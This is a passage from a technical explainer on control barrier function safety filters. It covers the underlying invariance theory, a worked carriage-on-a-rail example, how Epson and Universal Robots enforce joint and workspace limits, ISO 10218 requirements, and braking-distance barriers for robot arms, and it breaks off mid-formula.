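# Safety filters that keep robots within their operating range and vehicles at a safe following distance

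## What a safe set of states is and how a filter enforces it

A safety filter is the part of a control system that checks every command before it reaches a machine and changes those that would put the machine in an unsafe state. Engineers have fitted such filters to robot arms, drones, walking robots, cars and heavy trucks. The method comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer machines by measuring what they do and correcting it. Its main attraction is a mathematical proof that, under certain assumptions, the machine will never leave the states its designers have declared safe.

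A machine's state is the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as its position and speed. The command is the quantity the control system can choose, such as a speed, a motor torque or a braking force. A nominal controller carries out the task, such as welding a seam or holding a cruising speed, and requests a new command many times a second. The safety filter sits between this controller and the machine. It takes in the current state and the requested command, and either passes that command on unchanged or replaces it with one that keeps the machine safe.

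Such a filter is separate from the nominal controller, so engineers specify the safe states and the filter without reference to how that controller works. As Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, the requested commands may come from a hand-designed controller, a learned controller or a person. The filter does the same calculation in each case, because all it takes from the source is the requested command. In *Constrained Robot Control Using Control Barrier Functions*, Rauscher, Kimmel and Hirche combine an arbitrary nominal control law with a filter that overrules it whenever necessary to enforce a robot's joint, workspace, velocity and force limits. Engineers can therefore rely on the limits without understanding or trusting the nominal controller, but they must trust the description of the safe states, the model that predicts what a command will do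 to the machine, and the sensors that measure the state.

### The safe set and forward invariance

Designers describe the safe states with a function h of the state x that is positive where some margin remains, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot joint, h can be the angle left before the end stop; for a car, it can be the gap to the vehicle ahead minus the required gap. The safe set consists of all states x with h(x) ≥ 0, and the states with h(x) = 0 form its boundary. Mathematicians call a set of this kind, where a function is at or above a given value, a superlevel set. A machine with several limits has one function for each, and its safe set is the overlap of the individual sets.

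A machine that is inside the set now may still be about to leave it. A safe set therefore needs to be forward invariant, which means that a machine that starts anywhere in it stays in it at all later times. Wabersich and colleagues give the example of a car on a bend. A wrong steering angle for a fraction of a second does not put the car off the road at once, but it can bring the car into a position and heading from which no later steering will keep it on the road.

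For this reason the safe set is usually smaller than the set of states the designers would permit. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) notes that designers generally cannot make every permitted state part of a forward-invariant set, and have to choose a subset in which the machine can start and then operate safely. Wabersich and colleagues' test case, a pendulum that a motor balances upright, shows how much smaller the safe set can be. The pendulum weighs 2 kg, is 1 m long and may lean up to 0.3 radians to either side, while the motor delivers at most 3 newton-metres. At a lean of about 0.15 radians, gravity alone produces a torque of 3 newton-metres. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians is in a permitted state, but it will fall whatever the motor does, so any usable h has to exclude that state.

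### Nagumo's condition at the boundary

How can one establish that a set is forward invariant without calculating every possible motion of the machine? The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo supplied the answer in 1942. In its modern form, Nagumo's theorem concerns a machine under a fixed controller and a smooth function h whose gradient (the vector of its slopes in each direction of the state) is nowhere zero on the boundary. The safe set is forward invariant if and only if

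dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0.

At each point on the boundary of the safe set, the motion must lead into the set or along its edge. Interior states need no check because a machine that moves continuously cannot leave the set without crossing the boundary.

The proviso about the gradient is easy to overlook, but *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) gives a counterexample that shows why it is needed. A single state x moves steadily at dx/dt = −1, and the function is h = x³, so the safe set is x ≥ 0. At the boundary, dh/dt = 3x² · (−1) = 0, which satisfies the inequality, yet x passes through zero and leaves the set. This happens because the slope of x³ is zero at that point, so dh/dt is zero whichever way x moves. Many functions describe the same set, and some of them are unsuitable.

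Nagumo's theorem leads directly to a simple filter. It passes every request while the machine is in the interior of the safe set and switches to a trusted backup controller at the boundary. Wabersich and colleagues tried this on the pendulum, with a nominal controller that commanded full torque alternately in each direction for six seconds. The pendulum stayed within its limits, but near the boundary the torque jumped rapidly between the request and the backup, an effect called chattering. In theory, the switches can become infinitely frequent. The usual remedy is to keep the backup controller on for a short time after each switch (0.01 seconds in this simulation). This time is hard to choose because a short interval leaves some chattering, while a long one means the filter rarely passes the nominal controller's requests.

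### The barrier condition

A control barrier function avoids the abrupt switch by limiting how fast h may fall everywhere in the set, with a limit that tightens towards the boundary. The barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The most common choice is a fixed multiple of h, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), which turns the condition into dh/dt ≥ −αh with a single number α, the decay rate, in units of "per second". Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly. At h = 0 the right-hand side is zero and Nagumo's condition reappears.

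The proof that h stays non-negative takes only a few lines in the linear case. Multiply h by the growing factor e^(αt) and differentiate the product:

d/dt [e^(αt) h] = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0.

The bracket on the right is non-negative because of the barrier condition, so the product never decreases and always remains at least as large as its starting value h(0). Dividing by e^(αt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt).

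By a comparison argument, h(t) never falls below h(0) e^(−αt), which is the fastest decrease the condition permits. So if h(0) is zero or more, h(t) stays zero or more, and if h(0) is positive, h does not reach zero in finite time.

For a general α, Konda and colleagues compare h with a solution w of dw/dt = −α(w) that starts from w = 0. They first shift the comparison curve so that it starts slightly below h and falls slightly faster than the condition permits. If h came down to meet the shifted curve, it would have the greater slope at the first meeting. It would then have been below the curve just before, which contradicts this being the first meeting. Letting the shift shrink to zero shows that h stays at or above w, and w stays at or above zero for every α one would use in practice. This proof doesn't use Nagumo's theorem and needs no condition on the gradient. The linear condition also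 rules out the counterexample with the cube, where dh/dt = −3x² and −αh = −αx³. The first is smaller than the second as soon as x drops below 3/α, so the condition is violated before the state reaches the boundary.

The barrier condition is stricter than a check at the boundary because it also restricts commands in the interior. A machine that moves fast towards its limit and stops abruptly on it satisfies Nagumo's condition but violates the barrier condition. The stricter condition makes braking gradual and lets the command vary continuously. With a very large α the filter comes close to a pure boundary check, and with a very small one the machine can only creep towards its limit. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that, for a bounded, closed safe set, every controller which keeps the set forward invariant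 satisfies the barrier condition for some α. For such a set, the condition excludes safe controllers only because the designer fixes α in advance. They also give an example of an unbounded set that is forward invariant although no α works.

The condition is, however, looser than requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, which would never let h fall. That rule is also safe, but under it a car that has opened a 60 m gap to the vehicle ahead could never let the gap shrink to 59 m. In the same paper, Ames and colleagues reject the rule as too restrictive in the interior of the set.

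The present condition developed from earlier work, beginning with Nagumo's paper on differential equations in general, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Other mathematicians rediscovered his result around 1970. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced barrier certificates, functions that prove a finished system safe because their zero level separates an unsafe region from every motion that starts in a given set. Wieland and Allgöwer (2007), in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, extended the idea to systems with a command still to choose, in effect requiring that some command keep h from falling. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced the relaxed condition, which lets h fall at a limited rate, in *Control Barrier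 Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2014). Their first version used a function that grows to infinity at the boundary, but the version now in general use has h go to zero there.

### The filter as a quadratic program

To turn the condition into a filter, engineers need a model of how the command affects the state. The standard form is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

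where u is the command, f describes what the machine does by itself and g describes what the command adds. By the chain rule, the rate of change of h is then also a fixed part plus a part proportional to u. With a = ∇h·f + α(h) and b = ∇h·g, both of which the filter can calculate from the current state, the barrier condition becomes

a + b·u ≥ 0.

This is one linear inequality in the command. It splits all conceivable commands into an acceptable half and an unacceptable half, and the boundary moves as the state changes. The function h is a control barrier function if the machine can execute at least one acceptable command at every state under consideration.

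Among the acceptable commands the filter picks the one closest to the request u_nom:

minimise ½|u − u_nom|² subject to a + b·u ≥ 0.

An optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is called a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones very quickly. Ames and colleagues reported in 2016 that related programs had run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars. Commercial software has since included the filter. MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions* documents a version for Simulink that solves such a program at each time step.

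With a single constraint and no limit on the size of the command, there is no need for a solver. If a + b·u_nom ≥ 0, the request is acceptable and u = u_nom. Otherwise

u = u_nom − (a + b·u_nom) b / |b|².

The bracket is negative in this case, so the correction pushes the command in the direction b, in which h responds most strongly. Substituting the corrected command into the condition gives a + b·u = 0, so the filter changes the request only as much as the condition requires.

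A filter that enforces several limits at once must satisfy several inequalities, and the solution depends on which of them bind. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for any number of constraints. It divides the states into regions, with one algebraic expression for each combination of binding constraints. The number of combinations grows very fast as constraints are added, so their method calls a solver only when the state crosses from one region into another. They want to avoid solvers in aircraft because engineers would have to certify the solver for all flight scenarios, and it may not produce an answer in time. They also say that solving a quadratic program at every step takes too much computation when training learned controllers, which requires many simulations in parallel.

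A filter chooses the input closest to the current request without knowing future requests, so it makes the smallest correction now but may have to make many more later. For the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues also calculated what an ideal filter would do if it knew all future requests. It overrode the nominal controller for somewhat under two seconds at the start and then let every later request through, including four seconds of full torque in alternating directions. The barrier filter in the same test eliminated the chattering, apart from jumps where the request itself jumped, but its safe set was noticeably smaller than the one a slower numerical method found for the same pendulum.

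### A carriage on a rail

The simplest complete case has one number for the state and one for the command. A carriage runs along a straight rail. Its position is p, in metres, and the command u is its speed, so dp/dt = u. It must not go beyond p = 1.0 m. The margin is h = 1.0 − p, which falls at the rate at which the carriage advances: dh/dt = −u. With a decay rate of α = 2 per second, the barrier condition is −u ≥ −2(1.0 − p), or

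u ≤ 2(1.0 − p).

At p = 0.9 m, the margin is 0.1 m and the highest acceptable speed is 0.2 m/s. If the nominal controller commands 0.5 m/s, the filter reduces the command to 0.2 m/s. The closed form gives the same result. With a = 0.2 and b = −1, a + b·u_nom = −0.3, so u = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The filter would leave a command of 0.1 m/s unchanged, along with any command to move backwards.

| Position p (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest speed, α = 2 per second (m/s) | Highest speed, α = 10 per second (m/s) |
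|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Suppose that the nominal controller requests a steady 0.5 m/s from p = 0 onwards. For the first 1.5 seconds the filter leaves the request unchanged. At p = 0.75 m the request reaches the limit and the carriage starts to slow down, so that t seconds later the remaining margin is 0.25 e^(−2t) metres. This is 3.4 cm after one second and about half a centimetre after two. With α = 10 the filter would not change the request before p = 0.95 m. A pure boundary check would let the carriage run at full speed to the end of the rail and then require it to stop instantly. A ban on any fall in h would keep the carriage at its starting point or let it move only backwards.

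For simplicity, the example assumes that the command sets the speed directly. Real motors produce force, so h has to be differentiated twice before the command appears. Engineers say that h then has relative degree two, and such a machine needs a more elaborate h.

### Controllers that act in steps

Digital controllers compute a command, hold it for a short interval and then compute the next. For a model that advances in such steps, the barrier condition takes the form

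h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now),

where α is now a plain fraction, greater than 0 and at most 1. The margin may shrink by at most that fraction in each step. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, prove the guarantee by applying the inequality to one step after another: after k steps the margin is still at least (1 − α)^k times the initial margin, which cannot be negative if the machine started in the safe set. The value α = 1 demands only that the next state be safe. Smaller values keep the machine further from the boundary, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains.

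If the carriage's controller acts every 0.1 seconds, the margin after one step is h − 0.1u. With α = 0.2, the condition is again u ≤ 2h. From p = 0.9 m, the carriage moves at 0.2 m/s and reaches p = 0.92 m after one step, so its margin shrinks by a fifth, from 10 cm to 8 cm.

Nagumo's condition has no general counterpart for a machine that moves in discrete steps, because the machine can cross the boundary without ever being on it. At p = 0.99 m the carriage is still in the interior, so a check applied only at the boundary would allow a request for 0.5 m/s, and one step later the carriage would be at 1.04 m, past the boundary. The continuous formula can also fail when steps are long. A speed of 2h, held for T seconds, leaves a margin of h(1 − 2T), which is negative when T exceeds half a second. The discrete condition prevents a negative margin at the sampling instants, but does not by itself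 cover the time between them.

The next state depends on the command, and h of the next state is generally no longer linear in the command. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, found that the filter becomes a nonlinear program, which is harder to solve reliably than a quadratic one. The carriage avoids this problem only because its motion and its h are both linear.

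### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem behind the filter has the form "if the following holds, the machine never leaves the safe set". Besides a smooth h and a filter output that varies regularly enough for the motion to be well defined, it rests on these assumptions:

- The machine starts inside the safe set. From outside, the barrier condition still does something useful: h is negative, so it has to rise, and the table shows the carriage at 1.05 m reversing at 0.1 m/s or more. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, regard this pull back towards the set as a practical advantage when noise or modelling errors have pushed a machine out. But the return is gradual, and the machine is in violation of its limit meanwhile.
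- The model is correct. The filter computes a and b from f and g, and errors in these go straight into the command. If a disturbance added an unmodelled 0.05 m/s to the speed of the carriage, a persistent forward request could bring it to rest 2.5 cm beyond the limit.
- The filter has the true state. Wabersich and colleagues assume continuous, direct measurement of it. A position sensor that reads 2 cm too low would shift the effective limit of the carriage to 1.02 m.
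- At every state that the machine can reach, some available command satisfies the condition.

The last assumption, that a safe command always exists, is the hardest to secure. It holds for the carriage because standing still is always acceptable inside the set. A heavier machine has actuator limits, the largest force or braking it can produce, and these may exclude every command that the barrier condition accepts. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the filter has no safe command to send. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, and they derive tests that show in advance whether it can happen in machines with linear models and linear limits. In practice, much of the work of designing a filter is finding a function h for which a safe command always exists. Wabersich and colleagues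 describe finding such an h under actuator limits as an open research question for complex machines in general.

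## Joint and workspace limits in commercial industrial robots

Robot manufacturers limited joint motion in software before Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada published the barrier condition in 2014. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for makers of industrial robots, already had a clause on such limits. Manufacturers' manuals describe a simpler method than a quadratic program, in which a safety controller compares the arm's position with a fixed range and slows or stops the arm. Manufacturers also consider how likely the filter itself is to break down, which the theory leaves out.

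The nominal controller here is the motion program, which the user writes and may change every week. A program usually keeps the arm within some region, but it may fail to do so if it contains an error. ABB's *Limiting devices for industrial robot cells* therefore distinguishes the operating space, which the application program needs, from the restricted space, which a safety measure enforces, and counts only the restricted space as a safe limitation.

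Epson, which makes four- and six-joint robots, enforces the restricted space with a safety board in the robot controller that monitors the arm. Installers enter the limits in a program called Safety Function Manager, while users write motion programs in different software. Universal Robots, a Danish company whose arms often work next to people, also separates safety functions from ordinary motion control. When one of its arms exceeds the force limit and stops, the standard controller moves it back slightly, and the company states that this movement is not part of the safety function. The German testing body TÜV Rheinland certifies the safety functions regardless of which motion program the customer later runs.

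### The limits as functions h

A joint at angle q with a permitted range from q_min to q_max has two margins:

h = q_max − q and h = q − q_min.

Each robot joint has two safety margins, the distance to its upper limit and the distance to its lower limit, and both must be zero or more. If a joint can turn from −90° to 120° and is at 100°, its margins are 20° and 190°. An arm with six joints has twelve such margins. Its safe set, the joint positions that satisfy all twelve, is a box in the space of joint angles.

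A safety plane limits the position of the tool in the room. The installer chooses a point p₀ on the plane and an arrow n of length one that points to the permitted side. For a monitored point p on the arm, surrounded by a sphere of radius r, the margin is

h = n·(p − p₀) − r.

This is the distance from the sphere to the plane, and it is negative when part of the sphere has crossed the plane. The controller calculates p from the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's segments. Universal Robots monitors the elbow, the flange that holds the tool, and up to two points on the tool with a radius around each. Epson uses spheres centred on joints 2, 3, 5 and 6 of its six-joint arms. A limit on the tool's orientation has the same form. If the tool is tilted by θ from a chosen direction and the maximum allowed tilt is θ_max, then h = θ_max − θ.

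A few monitored points are enough for most of the arm because the permitted side of a plane is convex. If two points lie on that side, so does the straight line between them. This doesn't cover a long workpiece that sticks out beyond the monitored points, so the installer has to choose the points and radii to account for it.

None of these functions depends on speed. A joint 5° from its limit has the same h whether it is still or turning at 200° per second, even though the moving joint may be unable to stop in time. Because motor torque is limited, the set h ≥ 0 is not forward invariant, so the safety controller or the installer has to allow for the arm's stopping distance.

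### Epson: a stop after the crossing

Epson's Joint Angle Limit, a paid option, leaves this to the installer. According to Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* (2025), the function reacts when the system detects that an axis has exceeded its range. It then triggers Safe Torque Off, which opens a relay and disconnects the motors from their power supply. In the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, this is one of three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Eliminate the mystery about safety* (2019) describes as follows:

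- Category 0 removes the power immediately. The stop is uncontrolled, and the arm can leave its programmed path.
- Category 1 uses the motors to brake the arm along its path and removes the power once it has stopped.
- Category 2 also brakes under power but leaves the power on, while the safety system monitors that the arm holds its position.

Epson equates Safe Torque Off with stop category 0, but a table in the same manual lists category 1 as the response when a joint leaves its range. The category affects the path and length of the stop. In both cases, the arm is already outside the range when the stop begins, and it travels further before it comes to rest.

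The design resembles the simple filter based on Nagumo's theorem, which works only if the backup action can reverse the motion at the boundary. Cutting the torque of a moving arm cannot reverse its motion there.

If a limit function reacts only after a joint has exceeded its range, the range should be set tighter than the real limit. Epson prescribes this for its standard function, Soft Axis Limiting. Suppose that a joint must never pass 120° because of a wall, and that it needs up to 15° to stop from full speed. Epson also lets a joint exceed the setting slightly without raising an error, by an amount that depends on the model and can approach 1°. The installer should then enter at most 120 − 15 − 1 = 104°. If the installer also activates Epson's monitored speed limit, only the stopping distance at that speed has to be subtracted. If that distance is 4°, the setting could rise to 115°.

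This margin reduces the working range at every speed. With the setting at 104°, an arm that moves slowly to 106° triggers the safety function, although it could have stopped within a fraction of a degree. The margin is also reliable only if the stopping distance used to set it is accurate. Epson refers installers to the figures in each robot's manual and warns that its simulator does not reproduce response times and stopping distances accurately.

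Epson requires no margin for stopping distance if the joint has a mechanical stop, a solid block that physically limits its travel. Both software limits are off in teaching mode, in which a person moves the robot with a handheld control unit. In this mode, the safety board enforces a speed limit of 250 mm/s instead.

### Universal Robots: a stop before the crossing

The joint position limit of a Universal Robots arm has the same h but acts earlier. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* states that the installer does not need to allow for stopping time or distance when setting the limit, because the arm will not violate it. The controller may slow the arm as the joint nears the limit, and if necessary it stops the arm before the joint gets there. For the wall at 120°, the installer can set the limit to 120° minus any tolerance the manufacturer specifies.

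To stop in time, the controller has to compare the remaining margin h with the distance d that the joint would still cover if the arm braked now. It must act while

h − d ≥ 0

still holds. Since d grows with speed, this condition depends on the whole state, and it picks out the smaller set from which the arm can still stop. The company does not publish its calculation in the table, but any method that keeps the promise has to respect this inequality. The next section derives d for a joint with a fixed maximum braking force.

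In effect, Epson's installer subtracts the largest possible d once, while Universal Robots' controller continually subtracts the current d. A slow Universal Robots arm can therefore use nearly its whole range, and only a fast one has to slow down early. But the controller's calculation has to be right at every moment. For instance, a heavier load generally lengthens the stop, so a controller that uses the wrong load value may brake too late.

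Universal Robots has sold both designs. The company explained in 2019 that its older CB3 arms made a protective stop after exceeding a limit, whereas its newer e-Series arms stop before exceeding one. As a backup, current arms still react if they do exceed a limit, going into a category 0 or category 1 stop, and they do the same if the safety system detects a fault in itself, according to the company's *Safety FAQ*.

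### Tolerances, stopping limits and planes that come too late

The guarantee that the arm will not cross a limit is subject to tolerances. The following table gives some of the tolerances Universal Robots lists, with each limit written as a function h.

| Limit | Margin h | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plane | distance from the monitored point to the plane | 40 mm |
| Tool orientation | permitted tilt minus actual tilt | 3° |
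| Tool speed | permitted speed minus actual speed | 50 mm/s |
| Stopping time | permitted time minus time the arm would need | 50 ms |
| Stopping distance | permitted distance minus distance the arm would need | 40 mm |

The company says the tool will not cross the plane, but it also gives a tolerance of 40 mm and does not explain how the two are consistent. A cautious reader would assume only that the tool stays within the slightly larger set h ≥ −40 mm. An installer who wants to protect a wall should then place the plane at least 40 mm in front of it.

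The last two rows limit the arm's speed rather than its position. The controller continuously monitors how long the arm would take to stop from its current motion and how far it would travel. If either value is about to exceed its limit, the controller slows the arm, and stops it if slowing is not enough. With a stopping-distance limit of 300 mm, for example, an installer should allow for up to 340 mm. Universal Robots recommends using both limits and says that operators who do so need not periodically re-measure the arm's stopping performance.

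Most limits can have two values, a normal one and a reduced one. The reduced settings can tighten the joint ranges, speeds, force and both stopping limits together. Either a safety plane or an external signal can trigger the change. With a plane, the change starts when the monitored point is 2 cm away, and the company specifies that the arm reaches the reduced settings within 2 cm of the plane. With an external signal, such as one from a scanner that detects a person, the change takes up to 500 milliseconds. A tool moving at 1 m/s can travel half a metre in that time, so the scanner has to detect the person early enough to allow for the delay. A later section covers separation limits that move with the person.

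An external signal can also switch a safety plane on and off. The tool may move freely while both input lines are at high voltage, and the plane is active when both are low, so a cut cable activates the plane. Universal Robots concedes that its guarantee can fail when a plane is switched this way. If the tool is moving towards the plane and has too little time or distance left to stop, the robot stops as fast as its stopping limits require, but the tool passes through the plane.

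This case illustrates the first assumption of the invariance theorem, that the machine must start inside the safe set. Switching on a plane in the middle of a motion creates a new h, and h − d may already be negative at that instant. No controller could then prevent the crossing, but the stopping-distance limit bounds how far the tool goes past the plane. If the limit is 300 mm and the plane becomes active when the tool is 100 mm away and moving straight towards it, the tool may stop 200 mm beyond the plane, or 240 mm with the tolerance. To rule out a crossing, the signal must come while the tool is at least 340 mm away.

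### How reliable the hardware is

The calculations above assume that the safety controller works, but sensors, processors and relays can fail. If the safety controller fails unnoticed, the robot runs without a safety filter. ISO 13849-1 therefore grades the safety-related parts of control systems on five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Epson and Universal Robots both say their safety functions meet level d with a Category 3 architecture.

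Level d corresponds to an average probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A failure is dangerous if it prevents the safety function from working when needed. A fault that only stops the arm unnecessarily does not count.

Category 3 describes how the hardware is built and is unrelated to the stop categories. Two independent channels carry out the safety function and check each other, so no single fault can disable it, although several undetected faults together can.

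Universal Robots states that each of its safety functions has a probability of dangerous failure below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At exactly that rate, an arm running continuously would lose a given function about once in 630 years on average, and about 160 out of 100,000 such arms would lose it in a year. The failure would harm someone only if the arm then moved toward the limit before anyone noticed the fault.

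The figure applies to the robot alone. If a scanner switches on a safety plane, the installer must add the scanner's failure probability to the robot's. For example, a scanner with a failure probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would bring the total to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would still be within level d on this measure.

The figure does not measure whether the limits are right. A safety controller with flawless hardware will still enforce a plane on the wrong side of the wall, or a range of 120° where the installer should have entered 104°. In Epson's system, for example, the safety board has its own record of where the tip of the tool is, which does not update when a programmer changes the tool settings in the programming software. If the programmer switched to a longer tool without updating the board, the board would keep checking the speed of a point that is no longer the tip. Epson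 asks users in its manual to keep the two settings consistent by hand. A checksum can reveal changes to the safety settings since the last inspection, but not whether the settings suit the workplace.

People therefore have to check the settings. Epson requires a test on the real controller before full operation, because a simulation is not enough. Universal Robots assigns the risk assessment to the integrator, the firm that combines the arm with a tool and installs it. Neither company's failure probability includes the chance that the integrator makes a mistake.

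### What ISO 10218-1 requires

The 2011 edition of the standard calls these functions "safety-rated soft axis and space limiting". Universal Robots' summary of the clause describes soft limits as software-defined limits on robot motion, and space limiting as keeping the arm inside or outside a geometric shape. The edition required performance level d with Category 3, according to two product managers interviewed in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), published by KEBA, an Austrian maker of robot controls.

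Manufacturers disagree on whether software may replace a mechanical stop. Epson warns that safety standards do not allow soft axis limiting to replace a single-axis mechanical stop. Universal Robots limits all axes of its arms in software. In 2019 it called this an acceptable alternative, including for the first axis, for which the standard mentions mechanical stops, and it had a certificate for its arms under the same standard.

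The third edition appeared in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) now has the heading "Software-based limiting", next to clauses on mechanical, electro-mechanical and dynamic limiting. The main change concerns how manufacturers may reach the required reliability. Roberta Nelson Shea (2022), in *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011*, presented the requirements of the draft submitted for the final ballot. She is responsible for technical compliance at Universal Robots, and warned that details could still change. In that draft:

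- Software-based limiting must reach performance level d. Category 3 is no longer compulsory if the probability of dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- Robot manufacturers may not use a risk assessment of their own to justify a lower level. Integrators, who work under the second part of the standard, may.
- If the robot also controls auxiliary axes, such as a rail on which the arm travels, space limiting must take these into account.
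- Very weak robots form a separate Class I with much lower requirements. They weigh less than 10 kg and, even without any limiting function, cannot exceed 50 newtons or 250 mm/s.

The KEBA interview gives the same threshold and raises the question of whether manufacturers will now build single-channel safety controllers. Nelson Shea considers the threshold difficult to reach with a single channel. Universal Robots publishes a figure well below the threshold, but for two-channel hardware. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, says the published edition usually requires level b for the weak robots.

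The published edition of the standard also has separate clauses on limiting stopping time and stopping distance. The draft that ISO (2021) circulated for comment included safety functions for stopping performance only in an annex of optional features. Nelson Shea's overview still listed both functions as optional, with level d applying if a manufacturer offers them. A robot can therefore meet the standard with a design like Epson's, where the installer works out the margin.

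Manufacturers are still moving to the new edition. In May 2026 Universal Robots reported that its current arms were certified under the 2011 edition and that it aimed for certification under the new one by January 2027. It expects its software limits and two-channel hardware to carry over. In *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, the company says that the old edition will lapse in spring 2027 and acknowledges that every manufacturer still has gaps to close. For example, manufacturers may now have to explain how a customer can use the robot's own safety functions to limit the travel of an auxiliary axis, which is one that is not part of the arm.

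## Keeping a robot arm inside its range when it cannot stop at once

The carriage on a rail could stop at once because its command was a speed. A robot arm's motors produce torque, which changes a joint's speed only gradually, so a barrier filter has to allow for the stopping distance, as manufacturers' joint limits do.

### Why the remaining angle is not enough

Let q be the joint angle in radians (one radian is about 57°), v the speed towards the upper limit and u the acceleration. A filter with a model of the arm can convert acceleration into torque, so the calculations below use acceleration as the command. The margin h = q_max − q changes at the rate

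dh/dt = −v,

and the command does not appear in it. The barrier condition reduces to v ≤ α(q_max − q), which is either true or false in the present state whatever u the filter chooses. In the closed-form filter, b is zero, so the correction would involve a division by zero.

The acceleration u appears only in the second derivative, d²h/dt² = −u. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) defines the relative degree as the number of differentiations needed before the command appears, so here it is two. The relative degree depends on both the limit and the type of command. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) lists the cases for robot arms. A joint's position limit has relative degree one if the controller commands speeds and two if it commands torques. Under torque commands,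 a speed limit has relative degree one, and a torque limit needs no barrier function because it restricts the command directly.

Many filters for robot arms command a speed and rely on a lower-level controller to produce it. Morton and Pavone argue that in fast motions the motors may lack the torque to follow the commanded speed. They simulated an arm whose tool had to move rapidly back and forth along a straight line that led out of the safe set. A speed filter kept the tool in the safe set but let it stray from the line, while a torque filter that included the torque limits kept it safe and on the line.

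The command is missing because the joint cannot stop at once. Suppose a joint can brake at no more than 5 rad/s² and approaches its limit at 1 rad/s. It needs 0.1 rad to stop. If the filter starts braking with only 0.05 rad left, the joint will pass its limit at about 0.7 rad/s even under full braking, although h was positive when the braking began.

### The braking-distance set

One remedy is to build the stopping distance d into h, as in the condition h − d ≥ 0 for Universal Robots' arms. A joint that brakes at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so d = v²/(2a). For motion towards the limit, the margin becomes

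h = q_max − q − v²/(2a).

For a joint at rest or moving away from the limit, h is still q_max − q. At 1 rad/s and a = 5 rad/s², braking must start 0.1 rad (just under 6°) before the limit. At 2 rad/s it must start 0.4 rad before, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) uses the same borderline case to calculate the highest safe acceleration for the next time step, which is the acceleration after which hard braking stops the joint exactly at its limit.

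Since h now contains the speed, the command appears after one differentiation:

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a).

With a linear decay rate α, the barrier condition for v > 0 is

u ≤ −a + aαh/v.

Inside the safe set, the right-hand side is never below −a, so full braking always satisfies the condition. At the boundary, full braking is the only command that satisfies it. Staying in the braking-distance set therefore never requires more braking than the actuator can provide, as long as the arm can always brake at the rate a.

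The designer has to add a rule that forbids outward acceleration when the joint is at rest exactly on its limit. In that state, dh/dt is zero for every acceleration, so the condition would let the joint accelerate out of its range. The invariance theorem does not apply there because the filter's output jumps at that point.

The braking deceleration *a* is difficult to choose. Suppose a motor can apply 10 newton-metres to a joint with an inertia of 1 kg·m², and gravity exerts up to 5 newton-metres in either direction, depending on the arm's posture. The joint can brake at 15 rad/s² in the best case and 5 rad/s² in the worst. A designer who wants a guarantee has to use the smallest value across all postures, loads and motions of the other joints, so the arm will brake earlier than necessary most of the time.

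Motors also need time to build up torque, so the 2020 method limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If jerk in the example is limited to 50 rad/s³, braking takes 0.1 seconds to reach full strength, and the stopping distance from 1 rad/s rises from 0.1 to about 0.15 rad.

*Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) calculates the acceleration bounds for joint position and speed directly, intersects them with the hardware's acceleration limits and converts the result into torque bounds. There is no simple braking-distance formula for avoiding collisions between parts of the same arm, so the paper simulates braking from many states. It labels a state safe if the arm comes to rest without touching itself, and trains a neural network on these labels to score new states. The self-collision check is therefore only as reliable as the network's predictions.

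For a whole arm, kinetic energy can take the place of the braking distance. Shaw Cortez, Verginis and Dimarogonas, in *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions*, use a function from earlier work by Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames:

h = k·c(q) − ½ vᵀM(q)v.

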